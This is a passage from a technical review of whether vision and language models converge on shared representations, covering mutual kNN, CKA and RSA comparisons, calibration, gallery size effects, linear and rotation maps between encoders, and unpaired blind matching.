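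A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could use RSA to compare a text-only model's vectors for the 18 colour words with an image encoder's vectors for patches of the same colours. They could then control for CIELAB distance, as Igali and Shamoi did, to see whether the two models share any structure beyond what each has in common with human vision.

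## Do vision models and language models arrange the same items alike?

Few researchers have compared how vision models and language models arrange cities, numbers or colours, but several have compared the two on general collections of captioned pictures. They give each picture to a vision model and its caption to a language model, then check whether pictures that lie close together in the vision model have captions that lie close together in the language model.

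### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions, taken from the WIT dataset. Their language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Their image encoders, which came in several sizes, were MAE, DINOv2, CLIP, CLIP further trained as a classifier, and models trained to classify labelled photographs.

They averaged the caption's vectors over its tokens at each layer of a language model, and took the one vector that summarises the whole image at each layer of an encoder. They computed mutual kNN with k = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest score. Using only the caption's last token instead of the average gave no strong signal.

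Language models that predicted web text better had neighbourhoods that agreed more with those of the vision encoders, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better encoders also agreed more with the language models. CLIP agreed with them most, presumably because it had learned from captions, and agreed less after further training as a classifier. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2 also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

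The scores were low, reaching only 0.16. Even at that score, on average fewer than two of the ten captions nearest to a given caption describe pictures that are among the ten nearest to its picture. Chance is about 0.01, so the models agree about sixteen times as often as unrelated ones would. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

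They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They think CKA is too strict because it also counts the exact similarity of unrelated items, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The trend became clearer as they shrank the neighbourhood used in a related score. Switching scores after one has failed makes a chance finding more likely, but they disclose the switch, and other researchers have since checked the trend.

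The same paper compares 78 vision models with each other on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more of 19 classification tasks resembled each other more. But most of the models were small networks trained on dozens of different image collections, some of them synthetic, so differences in training data may explain why the weak models varied more.

### What remains after calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the cross-modal experiment with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same model families and 1,024 items from WIT. Gröger and colleagues applied null calibration to each score and correlated the raw and calibrated scores with the language models' ranking by ability:

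| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

After calibration, model ability accounts for about 20% of the variation in CKA (a correlation of 0.45), compared with 74% before. Most of the apparent global convergence therefore came from the larger models' width and depth.

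Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA whose kernel falls off so quickly that only very close pairs count. After calibration, this version showed no alignment. The models increasingly match in which items are close to each other, but not in how close they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods and not on a shared overall geometry. They found the same pattern with video encoders in place of image encoders, though neighbourhood agreement rose clearly with language ability only for the two largest encoders.

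The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the platonic one but doesn't refute it. If two models had exactly the same geometry up to rotation and scaling, every item would have the same neighbours in both, so the platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one. The reverse doesn't follow, because two models can share neighbours and still differ in their overall layout. Gröger and colleagues therefore call their hypothesis a refinement.

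Matching overall layouts guarantee matching neighbours only when the layouts match exactly. Two models could put a thousand kinds of object in the same places but arrange the individual pictures of each kind differently. Their overall layouts would be nearly identical, but their lists of closest neighbours would have little in common.

### Ten neighbours among millions

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that a set of 1,024 items is too small for an item's nearest neighbours to be similar to it. One example, from the paper's first version, is the caption "Lighthouse on Schiermonnikoog" (a Dutch island). Among 1,024 captions, its nearest neighbours in OpenLLaMA include a Welsh beach, a Swiss mountain and a street in Vienna. Among a million, they include a beach on Schiermonnikoog, a map of its national park and lighthouses on other islands.

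Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the gallery, the set from which both models pick neighbours, to see what happens when closer neighbours are available. They used up to a million pairs from WIT and up to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned web images, after removing most duplicates. As the gallery grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, mutual kNN between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

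Comparing a fixed number of nearest neighbours is a stricter test in a larger gallery, because ten items are 0.98% of 1,024 but only 0.001% of a million. Models of the same modality still agree under the stricter test. The 3B and 13B versions of OpenLLaMA had the same nearest neighbour between 59% and 62% of the time at every gallery size, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so between 35% and 45% of the time. These pairs share a training recipe, which makes agreement easier. DINOv2 and CLIP don't, and they agreed less. But the scores of same-modality pairs fell by at most half, while the cross-modal score fell fiftyfold over the same range of gallery sizes.

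The cross-modal score hardly changed with gallery size when Koepke and colleagues always took the nearest 1% of the gallery as neighbours. In a gallery of a million items, that is 10,000 neighbours, which would be enough to include every picture of ten kinds of object if the gallery covered a thousand kinds equally. The trend with language ability also depends on the share of the gallery counted as neighbours. It appears with 10 neighbours among 1,024 items and with 10,000 among a million, but disappears with 10 among a million.

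The fall doesn't seem to depend on details of the set-up, because it also occurred when the researchers chose the best layers again for each gallery, used larger models or other model families, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words. Text paired with video or sound showed the same pattern in galleries of up to 100,000 items. In these video and sound tests, stronger language models agreed slightly more with the video encoder but no more with the audio encoder.

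Even so, 0.008 is about 12,000 times the overlap expected between two random sets of ten neighbours from 15 million items. For 1,024 items, the score is 14 times chance. (The paper puts the first figure at about 800, which seems to use the chance level for a million items.) Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance by a large factor shows partial overlap, not convergence. That seems to answer the claim that models end up with the same geometry, but it doesn't show that the fine structure of the two models is unrelated.

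### Several captions for one picture

Images and captions do not always match one to one. In the full WIT collection, 24.6% of images have more than one caption and 7.1% of captions go with more than one image. Koepke and colleagues tested how this affects the mutual kNN score (k = 10), using a dataset with twelve generated images for each text prompt. The score fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they raised the number of images per prompt from one to twelve. In a similar test with up to eleven captions per image, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008.

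These falls give almost no information about the models. Once a prompt has twelve images, each image has eleven others from the same prompt, enough to fill its list of ten nearest neighbours. The researchers removed repeated copies of the prompt from the text gallery, so the prompt's own neighbours could only be other prompts. The two lists could therefore hardly overlap, however similar the models were. On the same vectors, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as images were added, and RSA between 0.56 and 0.59. Koepke and colleagues therefore attribute the falls to the measure, though the first version of their paper left the cause open.

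### Do newer language models continue the trend?

If convergence continues with scale, better language models should keep agreeing more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues took 19 language models from the original study and fitted straight lines that predict agreement with DINOv2 from performance on six benchmarks. They then applied the lines to 36 newer models with public weights, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The table gives the R² of these lines for both sets of models, with calibrated scores for RSA and CKA:

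| Benchmark | Mutual kNN, original / newer | RSA, original / newer | CKA, original / newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.75 / 0.30 | 0.60 / −0.26 | 0.21 / −0.42 |
| Wikitext (predicting text) | 0.73 / 0.49 | 0.69 / −0.07 | 0.32 / −0.31 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 / −0.58 | 0.57 / −0.63 | 0.18 / −0.75 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 / −1.75 | 0.24 / −1.43 | 0.05 / −1.22 |
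| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.43 / −0.66 | 0.26 / −0.62 | 0.05 / −0.49 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 / −1.41 | 0.33 / −1.11 | 0.09 / −1.28 |

For mutual kNN, the trend partly continues on the two benchmarks closest to what language models train on. On the other four, agreement seems to level off. Instruction tuning and similar later training don't explain this, because newer models without such training also depart from the trend lines.

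The negative values could arise even if agreement were still rising, but more slowly than the line predicts. A model can also improve on GSM8K through extra training on mathematics, which has no obvious effect on how it arranges image captions. Text prediction is therefore the fairer measure, and the results on it are mixed. Every comparison used DINOv2, in four sizes. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed encoder can limit agreement and that they haven't tested what happens when the vision and language models both improve.

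The figures for the original 19 models also make the distinction between local and global convergence less clear. On the first two benchmarks, the R² for CKA corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, close to the 0.45 that Gröger and colleagues found. But RSA is also a global score, and its R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8, almost as high as for mutual kNN. So whether a global trend remains after calibration depends on which global score is used. One possible reason is that even weak models share the few main directions that dominate CKA, while better models also agree on some of the lesser ones.

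### Which part of the layout do they share?

Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet's validation set, whose 1,000 labelled classes let them separate broad categories from finer detail. They had Google's Gemini write captions of various lengths for the photographs, and they calibrated all the scores. Their ceiling was the agreement between pairs of vision models given the same photographs. Measured by RSA, this agreement was about 0.95 within a model family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3.

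Cross-modal agreement reached 83% to 92% of the vision ceiling in CKA but only 51% to 58% in RSA. To explain the difference, the researchers rebuilt each model's vectors from a limited number of its main directions of variation. Between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA fell by only 0.01, because those three directions carry 80% of its weight, although they account for less than a third of either model's variance. When the researchers compared two vision models or two language models in the same way, adding the remaining directions lowered agreement by at most 0.02, which shows that those directions aren't noise.

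Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist von Uexküll's word for the world as each species perceives it.

The evidence for different main and lesser directions is strong, but it doesn't map neatly onto categories and details. With 15 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, over 99.9% of pairs join two different classes. The RSA score therefore depends almost entirely on questions such as whether a bookshop is nearer to a teapot than to a lizard, which Huh and colleagues would regard as unimportant. When Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately inside each class, it reached 77% to 85% of the vision ceiling, so the shortfall was much smaller there. (Vision models may also agree less with each other within a class, which would make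 that ceiling easier to approach.)

A retrieval test in the first version of the paper also suggests that some detail is shared. With 49 photographs per class in the gallery, DINOv2's nearest neighbour belonged to the right class 46.1% of the time and OpenLLaMA's 58.0%. The two models chose the same item about 11% of the time. If they had always chosen the same class and then picked one of its 49 items at random, they would have agreed only 2% of the time, so they must share some order within classes, unless near-duplicate photographs account for the difference. Koepke and colleagues instead took the 11% figure as evidence that the models organise each class differently.

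When the gallery held only one photograph per class, the models chose the same item 23.1% of the time, about twice as often as they both chose the right class. They often made the same mistake, such as matching a bookshop with a library. The structure they share therefore includes which categories resemble each other.

### Local or coarse?

Gröger and colleagues call an item's ten nearest neighbours out of 1,024 local, which is accurate compared with CKA, a measure that uses every pair of items. Koepke and colleagues call the same neighbourhood coarse, since ten neighbours out of a million would be a much finer test. They also argue that the neighbourhood agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that doesn't both reflect the same coarse overlap.

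That may be partly right, because two models that only sorted pictures into the same categories would share many neighbours at the 1% level. Shuffling the pictures only within each category would show how much of the agreement the categories don't explain.

Gröger and colleagues mainly ask whether global similarity rises with model ability, while Koepke and colleagues also ask how high it is. On the WIT pictures with Gemini's captions, calibrated CKA between language models and DINOv2 rose from 0.66 to 0.82 as the captions got longer, and RSA rose from 0.48 to 0.64. Gröger and colleagues used the original Wikipedia captions, which gave lower scores, so they could have found little growth in global similarity even if the models had a good deal of it.

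### The best reply for the original hypothesis

Huh and colleagues expect models' agreement on data like these to stop at a cap that depends on how much information the two inputs share. A sentence can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to express a belief in freedom of speech in a photograph. In a preliminary test, they had Llama 3 shorten very detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and the language models agreed better with the vision models on the longer versions.

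Koepke and colleagues confirm that longer captions increase agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stop somewhere between 100 and 250 words, at a level well below the ceiling for models of the same kind. They conclude that missing information isn't the main obstacle, since each kind of model represents fine detail consistently.

This ceiling is generous, though, because two vision models receive the same pixels and two language models receive the same words, while even a 500-word caption contains different information from the picture. A fairer ceiling would come from two language models given descriptions written independently by two people, or two vision encoders given different photographs of the same object. If those pairs also scored around 0.6, the differences between their inputs could explain the cross-modal gap. If they stayed near 0.9, the gap would have to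 come from something specific to vision and language. Averaging a long caption's vectors over hundreds of tokens may also blur the details that the extra words supply.

Under this defence, almost any low score is compatible with the hypothesis unless someone can estimate the cap for a particular set of pictures and captions. The saturation in newer language models is harder to explain this way, because better models should at least approach the cap, but they may have already reached it for short Wikipedia captions.

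*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but considers it unlikely that the models and their capacity fully explain the convergence, because representations also depend on the data researchers feed in. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the platonic interpretation, noting that the argument for a common endpoint assumes observations correspond one-to-one with what is observed. Landau and Keren suspect that some of the alignment reflects spurious correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations expands. Calibration accounts for chance correlations, but it can't rule out a shared cause such as overlapping web data.

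### From photographs to maps, dates, numbers and colours

None of these tests isolates space, time, number or colour. Wikipedia pictures and ImageNet classes differ mainly in the kind of thing they show, and the three directions that vision and language models share presumably reflect that. Position may lie in directions that account for less of the variation, as it does for place names in Llama-2, so two models could score highly on general pictures without sharing a map, or share a map that barely affects the score.

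The information cap also differs between these domains. The caption of the Schiermonnikoog lighthouse names the island, but the photograph may contain little to distinguish the lighthouse from others elsewhere. A caption can also give a year that a viewer could only guess from the clothes or cars in the picture. Colour and the number of objects are visible in the picture, but a short caption often omits them. Any of these mismatches could cause a low cross-modal score on ordinary captions. A direct test would use items for which both inputs specify the property. For example, city names could be paired with the average vector of many photographs from each city, since averaging would largely cancel out differences in weather and subject matter.

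Neighbourhood size matters here as well. Each month has two neighbours in the calendar, or 18% of the other eleven months, so agreement on the ring of months is much coarser than agreement on 10 items in 1,024. The collapse in large galleries is therefore not evidence against a shared ring. A detailed map requires finer agreement, since ten neighbours are only 0.025% of Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places. That is well within the range where vision and language models stop agreeing about general pictures.

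## Can a linear map connect a vision encoder to a language model?

Besides comparing lists of neighbours, a researcher can test whether a vision model and a language model agree by fitting a map from one model's vectors to the other's and trying it on new items. This requires two *frozen* encoders, whose weights no longer change, and a set of paired examples, such as photographs and their captions. The vision vectors form a matrix $X$ and the text vectors a matrix $Y$, with one pair per row. The map is a matrix $W$ that brings $XW$ as close as possible to $Y$. If it also sends new photographs close to their captions, the two models have something in common, though how much depends on which maps the researcher allows.

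### Stretching and turning

Least squares allows any matrix:

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2 = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$$

This map can stretch the vision vectors as well as turn them, so its success is evidence of shared information. The orthogonal map behind the Procrustes distance is stricter. It allows only rotation and reflection, so it tests for shared shape. The map is $\hat Q = UV^\top$, where $X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top$.

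In the example below, the text encoder arranges concepts as the vision encoder does, but rotated a quarter turn and stretched threefold along one axis. The researcher fits both maps to concepts A and B, then tests them on C and D.

| Concept | Image vector | Text vector | Least-squares map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fitted) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B (fitted) | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | (−1, 0) |
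| C (new) | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| D (new) | (3, 1) | (−3, 3) | (−3, 3) | (−1, 3) |

The least-squares map puts every concept in the right place. The rotation can't reproduce the stretch, and it maps C's picture to a vector that points in exactly the same direction as D's text vector, so a search by cosine similarity returns D's word. If D's word weren't on the list, the search would return C's word. Two encoders with different geometries can therefore pass a test with a few well-separated options and fail one with closer alternatives.

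(Least squares would have fitted A and B exactly whatever their text vectors were, so only C and D test it.)

### Feeding pictures to a language model

*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) connected several image encoders to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text. Each encoder turns a picture into between 2 and 196 vectors. A single linear layer converts these into vectors of the size GPT-J uses for tokens. GPT-J reads them, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues with a caption. The researchers trained only the linear layer, on about three million captioned pictures.

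They chose encoders with different amounts of exposure to language. The caption scores below are CIDEr-D, which is higher when a caption shares informative words with captions written by people. The last two columns give accuracy on questions about pictures, first with no worked examples in the prompt, then with four.

| Encoder | What it learned from | Captions, NoCaps | Captions, COCO | Questions, no examples | Questions, four examples |
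|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEIT, random weights | nothing | 4.4 | 5.2 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | nothing | 5.0 | 4.8 | 25.3% | 37.4% |
| BEIT | images alone | 18.9 | 22.3 | 24.9% | 31.7% |
| NF-ResNet50 | photographs with category labels | 28.5 | 36.2 | 27.6% | 39.2% |
| BEIT, trained further | images, then category labels | 45.3 | 51.0 | – | – |
| CLIP | images with captions | 43.9 | 54.9 | 33.3% | 40.3% |
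| No picture | – | – | – | 20.6% | 37.0% |

The image-only version of BEIT was trained without text, yet captions generated from its vectors scored about four times as high as those from the same network with random weights. The linear layer, which has about four million weights for BEIT, therefore can't produce this result by itself. But when the prompt included four examples, GPT-J answered questions better without a picture than with BEIT's vectors.

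A test on photographs of 50 kinds of animal suggests why. The caption named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50, 13% with image-only BEIT and 0.4% with a random network. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, it was about as closely related to the right one as in CLIP's mistakes, according to WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a tree of categories. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on coarse visual properties but not the categories that words mark. (The similarity of the mistakes is weaker evidence than it seems. The animals are all mammals, and any two mammals are fairly close in WordNet.)

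Training BEIT further on category labels more than doubled its caption scores. Of the comparisons in the table, this one best isolates the effect of training because the architecture stayed the same. The other encoders also differ in design and in how many vectors they pass on. Labels are words, so much of the match between a typical vision encoder and a language model may come from labels and captions rather than from pictures.

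Training more than the linear layer made little difference. When the researchers also trained CLIP's encoder and added trainable layers inside GPT-J, caption scores fell slightly, to 38.7 on NoCaps and 47.5 on COCO.

The test can't establish that the two kinds of model learn structurally similar concepts, though Merullo and colleagues take their results as evidence that they do. The linear layer can stretch the vision encoder's space, and GPT-J only has to be able to use the output, which needn't resemble the vector of any real word. In effect this is model stitching, which can succeed between networks that represent different things. GPT-J can also fill gaps by guessing. Once it has written "the beach", it may add "building a sandcastle" because those words often go together.

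### Finding the word for a picture

Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used the stricter map, a rotation. They represented each concept by the average vector of its photographs and each word by its average vector over Wikipedia sentences. If one model's vectors had more dimensions than the other's, they reduced them to the same number by keeping the directions of greatest variation. They fitted the rotation to 70% of the concepts, roughly 5,000, and then used it to find the matching words for the remaining 2,160 or so in a list of 79,059.

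The table shows how often the right word was among the 100 nearest. Chance is 0.15%. Each figure is an average over three groups of concepts that the paper scores separately.

| Language model | With MAE (images alone) | With ResNet-152 (labelled photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT large, 0.3 billion parameters | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 43% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 52% | 63% |
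| OPT, 30 billion | 56% | 64% |

These four models differ in more than size, but scores also rose with language model size within each family. Making the vision model larger helped less. The trend also appears without a vision model. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) rotated language models' representations onto vectors computed from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts, and larger models fitted better. In the best case, the right word was among the 50 nearest of 4,000 more than 60% of the time, compared with 1.25% by chance.

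The rotation's own parameters don't explain the success. When Li and colleagues tried to rotate OPT onto a copy of itself with the words shuffled, the score on new items was 0.11%. Matching pictures to words represented only by their length and frequency gave 0.61%.

Counting a match anywhere in the nearest 100 words is a lenient test, though. Li and colleagues estimate that a word's 100 nearest neighbours span a broad category, while its nearest ten are synonyms and grammatical forms. The best pair of models ranked the right word first only about one time in twenty. The paper gives two figures for how often the right word was among the nearest ten, one in five and about a third. For pictures of a royal palm, the nearest words included "palm" and "coconut palm" but also "palazzo" and "palisades", which suggests that OPT arranges words partly by spelling.

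Success also depended heavily on the concept. These are the scores for ResNet-152 and OPT:

| Property | Easiest group | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings | one: 57% | four or more: 25% |
| Frequency of the name | outside the 100,000 most frequent: 64% | the 10,000 most frequent: 25% |
| Variety of the word's contexts | low: 68% | high: 44% |
| Variety of the photographs | low: 71% | high: 58% |

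A word with several meanings gets a vector that averages them, while the photographs show only one. This probably also explains much of the effect of frequency, since common words tend to have more meanings. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports the opposite trend between pairs of text models, which agree more about frequent words than rare ones. The two results can both hold because models presumably learn frequent words more accurately, and two text models can agree about a mixture of meanings that no set of photographs would reproduce.

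A rotation fitted only to nouns also partly worked for adjectives and verbs. In a smaller list of 1,690 words, the right word was among the nearest 100 for 57% of adjectives and 61% of verbs, compared with about 6% by chance. But the right word ranked first for under 1% of adjectives and no verbs.

Li and colleagues argue that language models and vision models trained without language supervision have only the world in common, so any similarity must come from it. MAE is their best evidence because it learned without labels. However, people had already sorted the test photographs by concept, and averaging at least 100 photographs of each concept removed differences in background and viewpoint. The result is therefore evidence of how the models arrange categories, but it provides little evidence of how they represent individual pictures.

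### Starting from a few hundred pairs

If two models arrange items alike, a researcher should be able to pair the items correctly by finding the pairing that makes the arrangements match. *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?* (Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues, 2024) checked that CKA could guide such a search. For 5,000 captioned pictures, the CKA between DINOv2 and a sentence encoder was 0.72. It fell to 0.46 when the researchers shuffled a fifth of the pairs, and to 0.01 when they shuffled all of them.

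They then supplied 320 correct pairs and asked for the pairing of 500 further pictures and captions. One method searches for the pairing with the highest CKA overall. Another, local CKA, adds one candidate pair at a time to the 320 known ones and checks how well it fits in. These are the results for DINOv2, with a least-squares map for comparison:

| Method | COCO, pairs correct | NoCaps, pairs correct | ImageNet-100, classes correct |
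|---|---|---|---|
| Least-squares map | 45.1% | 38.1% | 73.5% |
| Search for the highest CKA | 66.0% | 57.7% | – |
| Local CKA | 64.3% | 58.7% | 67.7% |
| CLIP's own image and text encoders | 97.1% | 99.5% | 86.1% |
| Chance | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% |

The CKA methods look much better on captions, but the comparison is uneven. A map from DINOv2's roughly 1,000 dimensions can fit 320 pairs exactly and still do badly on new ones, and penalising large weights or allowing only rotations might have helped it. The researchers also chose the known pairs for the CKA methods to cover the range of pictures, while the least-squares map used random pairs. That choice alone improved the CKA search's score by about eight percentage points. On the 100 image classes, the simple map did better than local CKA.

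The CKA results also depend partly on rescaling the encoders' embeddings. Before matching, Maniparambil and colleagues divided each dimension by its standard deviation, which stretches the original arrangement. In one test, the CKA search matched 65.5% of the pairs with this step and 56.2% without it.

### Matching with no pairs at all

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, removed the known pairs altogether. They computed the distances $D_{ij}$ between the average image vectors of all pairs of classes, and the distances $D'_{ij}$ between the vectors for the class names. They then looked for the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

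$$\sum_{i,j}\big(D_{ij} - D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big)^2$$

This is the idea behind the colour matching by Kawakita and colleagues, with each class matched to exactly one name. Mathematicians call it a *quadratic assignment problem*, because how well each match fits depends on all the others. Ten classes can be paired with ten names in 3,628,800 ways, few enough for a computer to check every one.

Pairing ten classes at random gets one right on average, or 10%. Most of the vision models did better. The best result with DINOv2 was 80% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. These are the best of many combinations of models. The results also varied with the choice of photographs. One DINOv2 model averaged 69.5% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 24 points.

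Schnaus and colleagues also tested the method without labels on the photographs. They grouped the photographs automatically by similarity and matched the groups to names, which classified up to 51.1% of the photographs correctly.

For larger problems, they used the true pairing to select subsets of the 100 classes in each of ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, choosing those on which the two models agreed best. Accuracy was high for small subsets and fell for large ones, and many of the successes had fewer than 40 classes. Because the subsets were chosen this way, the results can't show how well the method would work on an ordinary set of classes.

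Selection alone could account for perfect matches on the smaller subsets. Ten classes can be paired in 3,628,800 ways. If the two models' arrangements were unrelated, each pairing would be equally likely to be the best one, so the chance that the best pairing was the true one would be 1 in 3,628,800. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten classes from 100, so we would expect nearly five million subsets to match perfectly by chance.

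| Classes chosen from 100 | Subsets expected to match perfectly by chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 4.8 million |
| 20 | about 220 |
| 30 | about 0.0000001 |

The procedure selects subsets for close agreement, not directly for perfect matches, so it might miss many of these subsets. Accurate matching of 30 or more classes is much better evidence, because chance would produce almost no perfect matches at that size. The ten-class results on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 don't have this problem, because nobody picked those classes for their agreement.

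Blind matching sometimes fails because of the search method rather than the models. In one ten-class test, the best-scoring pairing was completely correct, but a widely used fast method returned worse pairings that averaged 38% correct. Li and colleagues also tried mapping without paired examples, and every algorithm failed. However, an algorithm could recover the correct map when it started from a slightly altered version of it.

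Symmetry is a more basic obstacle, as Schnaus and colleagues point out. If two models both arranged the months in a regular ring, there would be 24 equally good pairings, one for each rotation and reflection of the ring, and no method could identify the right one. Blind matching can therefore fail even when two geometries are identical. A map of cities is less vulnerable because cities are irregularly spaced.

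### Pooling many encoders

Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, scaled unpaired matching to tens of thousands of pictures. They started from Wasserstein Procrustes, a method that repeatedly uses the current rotation to pair a batch of pictures with a batch of texts, then fits a new rotation to those pairs. If the initial rotation is poor, errors in the pairs and the rotation can reinforce each other.

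Their improvement relies on having several encoders of each kind:

1. Run every vision encoder on the same pictures, join the resulting vectors end to end, and keep the 768 main directions. Do the same with the text encoders and a set of texts.
2. Use Wasserstein Procrustes to find one rotation $C$ between the two pools.
3. Fit a rotation $Q_v$ from each vision encoder into the image pool, and a rotation $R_\ell$ from each text encoder into the text pool. This needs no guessing, because the items in a pool are the same for all its encoders.
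4. Combine them into $W_{v\ell} = Q_v C R_\ell^\top$, which connects any vision encoder to any text encoder.

They fitted the maps to about 41,000 COCO images and 41,000 captions, none of which belonged to those images. They tested 21 combinations of encoders from five random starts each, 105 fits in all. The error is the share of captions that rank above an image's true caption, and a fit counts as failed if the error exceeds 0.05. The last column shows how often the top-ranked caption was right for images in another dataset, Flickr30k.

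| Method | True pairs used | Mean error | Failed fits, of 105 | Top caption right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0 | 0.478 | 105 | 0.1% |
| mini-vec2vec | 0 | 0.230 | 102 | 1.1% |
| Wasserstein Procrustes, one pair of encoders at a time | 0 | 0.146 | 68 | 6.2% |
| Pooled encoders | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 22.0% |
| Rotation fitted to true pairs | 41,391 | 0.004 | 0 | 36.0% |
| Chance | – | 0.5 | – | 0.1% |

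Pooling seems to help because it makes the image and text arrangements more alike. The CKA between the two pools was 0.73, compared with 0.48 to 0.68 for individual pairs of encoders. Averaging over several encoders presumably cancels some of the peculiarities of each. But adding two versions of MAE, which agreed poorly with the other encoders, made some fits collapse until the researchers gave those versions less weight.

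For one combination of encoders, pooling without any pairs did as well as an ordinary rotation fitted to between 200 and 500 true pairs. When Yin and colleagues added some true pairs to the pooled fit, it beat eight methods designed for small numbers of pairs, including SOTAlign, at every number of pairs they compared. They ran all eight methods themselves, and those methods didn't have the extra information from a collection of encoders.

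In 2025, Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, and Dar the simpler mini-vec2vec, to translate between text encoders. That is probably easier than linking a vision encoder to a language model, so vec2vec's poor result here doesn't show that it fails at its original task. When Yin and colleagues applied pooling to English and Chinese sentence encoders, the error was 0.0018, close to the 0.0015 for a rotation fitted to true translations. In one run, the correct Chinese sentence ranked first for 89.5% of the English sentences, compared with 92.9% with true pairs.

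The method failed on two specialised collections, one of X-rays and other medical images with captions and one of molecules with descriptions, with an error of about 0.5 on each. Rotations fitted to true pairs had errors of 0.15 and 0.056, so a usable map existed for both collections. But the wrong maps scored better in the unpaired search than these correct ones, so searching longer would not have helped. The two arrangements were too different for the best geometric match to be the correct one.

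### Untrained encoders and fine distinctions

An untrained network can also share some structure with a language model. Schnaus and colleagues measured the alignment between captions and pictures while shuffling more and more of the pairs. The alignment fell steadily for trained vision encoders, networks with random weights and raw pixel values, so all three must contain some information about the true pairing. Photographs of farm animals, for instance, often have a green background, which makes their pixel values similar. A random network roughly preserves the distances between pixel values, so it keeps these similarities.

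The alignment was much weaker without training, and random networks' low caption scores in the GPT-J experiment also suggest that pixels explain only a small part of the results. Still, a score above chance doesn't by itself show that a vision encoder has learned anything relevant. Li and colleagues used three baselines, but none was an untrained vision network or a set of pixel values, so it is unclear how much of MAE's 56% such a baseline would reach.

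Linear maps have been less accurate on larger and finer sets of classes. With 320 known pairs, the least-squares map from DINOv2 correctly classified 73.5% of pictures from ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. A rotation that Yin and colleagues fitted to over 41,000 captioned pictures correctly classified 19.3% on the full set of 1,000 classes, where chance is 0.1%. The two tests also used different encoders and training pairs, so comparing them doesn't show how much the extra classes alone reduced accuracy. The rotation was also weak at telling apart models of aircraft and types of traffic sign.

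The small average errors on COCO also include many near misses. An error of 0.010 in a gallery of 40,504 captions means that about 400 of them rank above the right one on average. For the rotation with true pairs, it is about 150. This fits the finding by Koepke and colleagues that agreement between vision and language models on nearest neighbours drops sharply in large galleries. A linear map usually finds the right region, which is consistent with the two models having similar categories but ordering the items within them differently.

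### Why a linear map might be enough

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers a possible explanation, although its experiments compare lists of neighbours and don't fit maps between encoders. It proposes that each item has a small number of attributes out of a large set. An apple might be red, round and edible. A model represents each attribute as a direction and each item as a weighted sum of its attributes' directions, plus noise:

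$$f(x) = A\,s(x) + \eta$$

Here $s(x)$ lists the weights of the item's attributes, most of them zero, and the columns of $A$ are the directions. An item has the same attributes in every model, but the weights, directions and noise depend on the model.

Suppose the weights are the same too. If the first model's directions are linearly independent, a linear map can recover $s(x)$ from that model's vectors and rebuild the second model's vectors exactly. If the directions are also at right angles and of equal length in both models, the map is a rotation. If the second model instead consistently gives some attributes more weight than the first does, a linear map still works but a rotation doesn't, as in the example with the threefold stretch.

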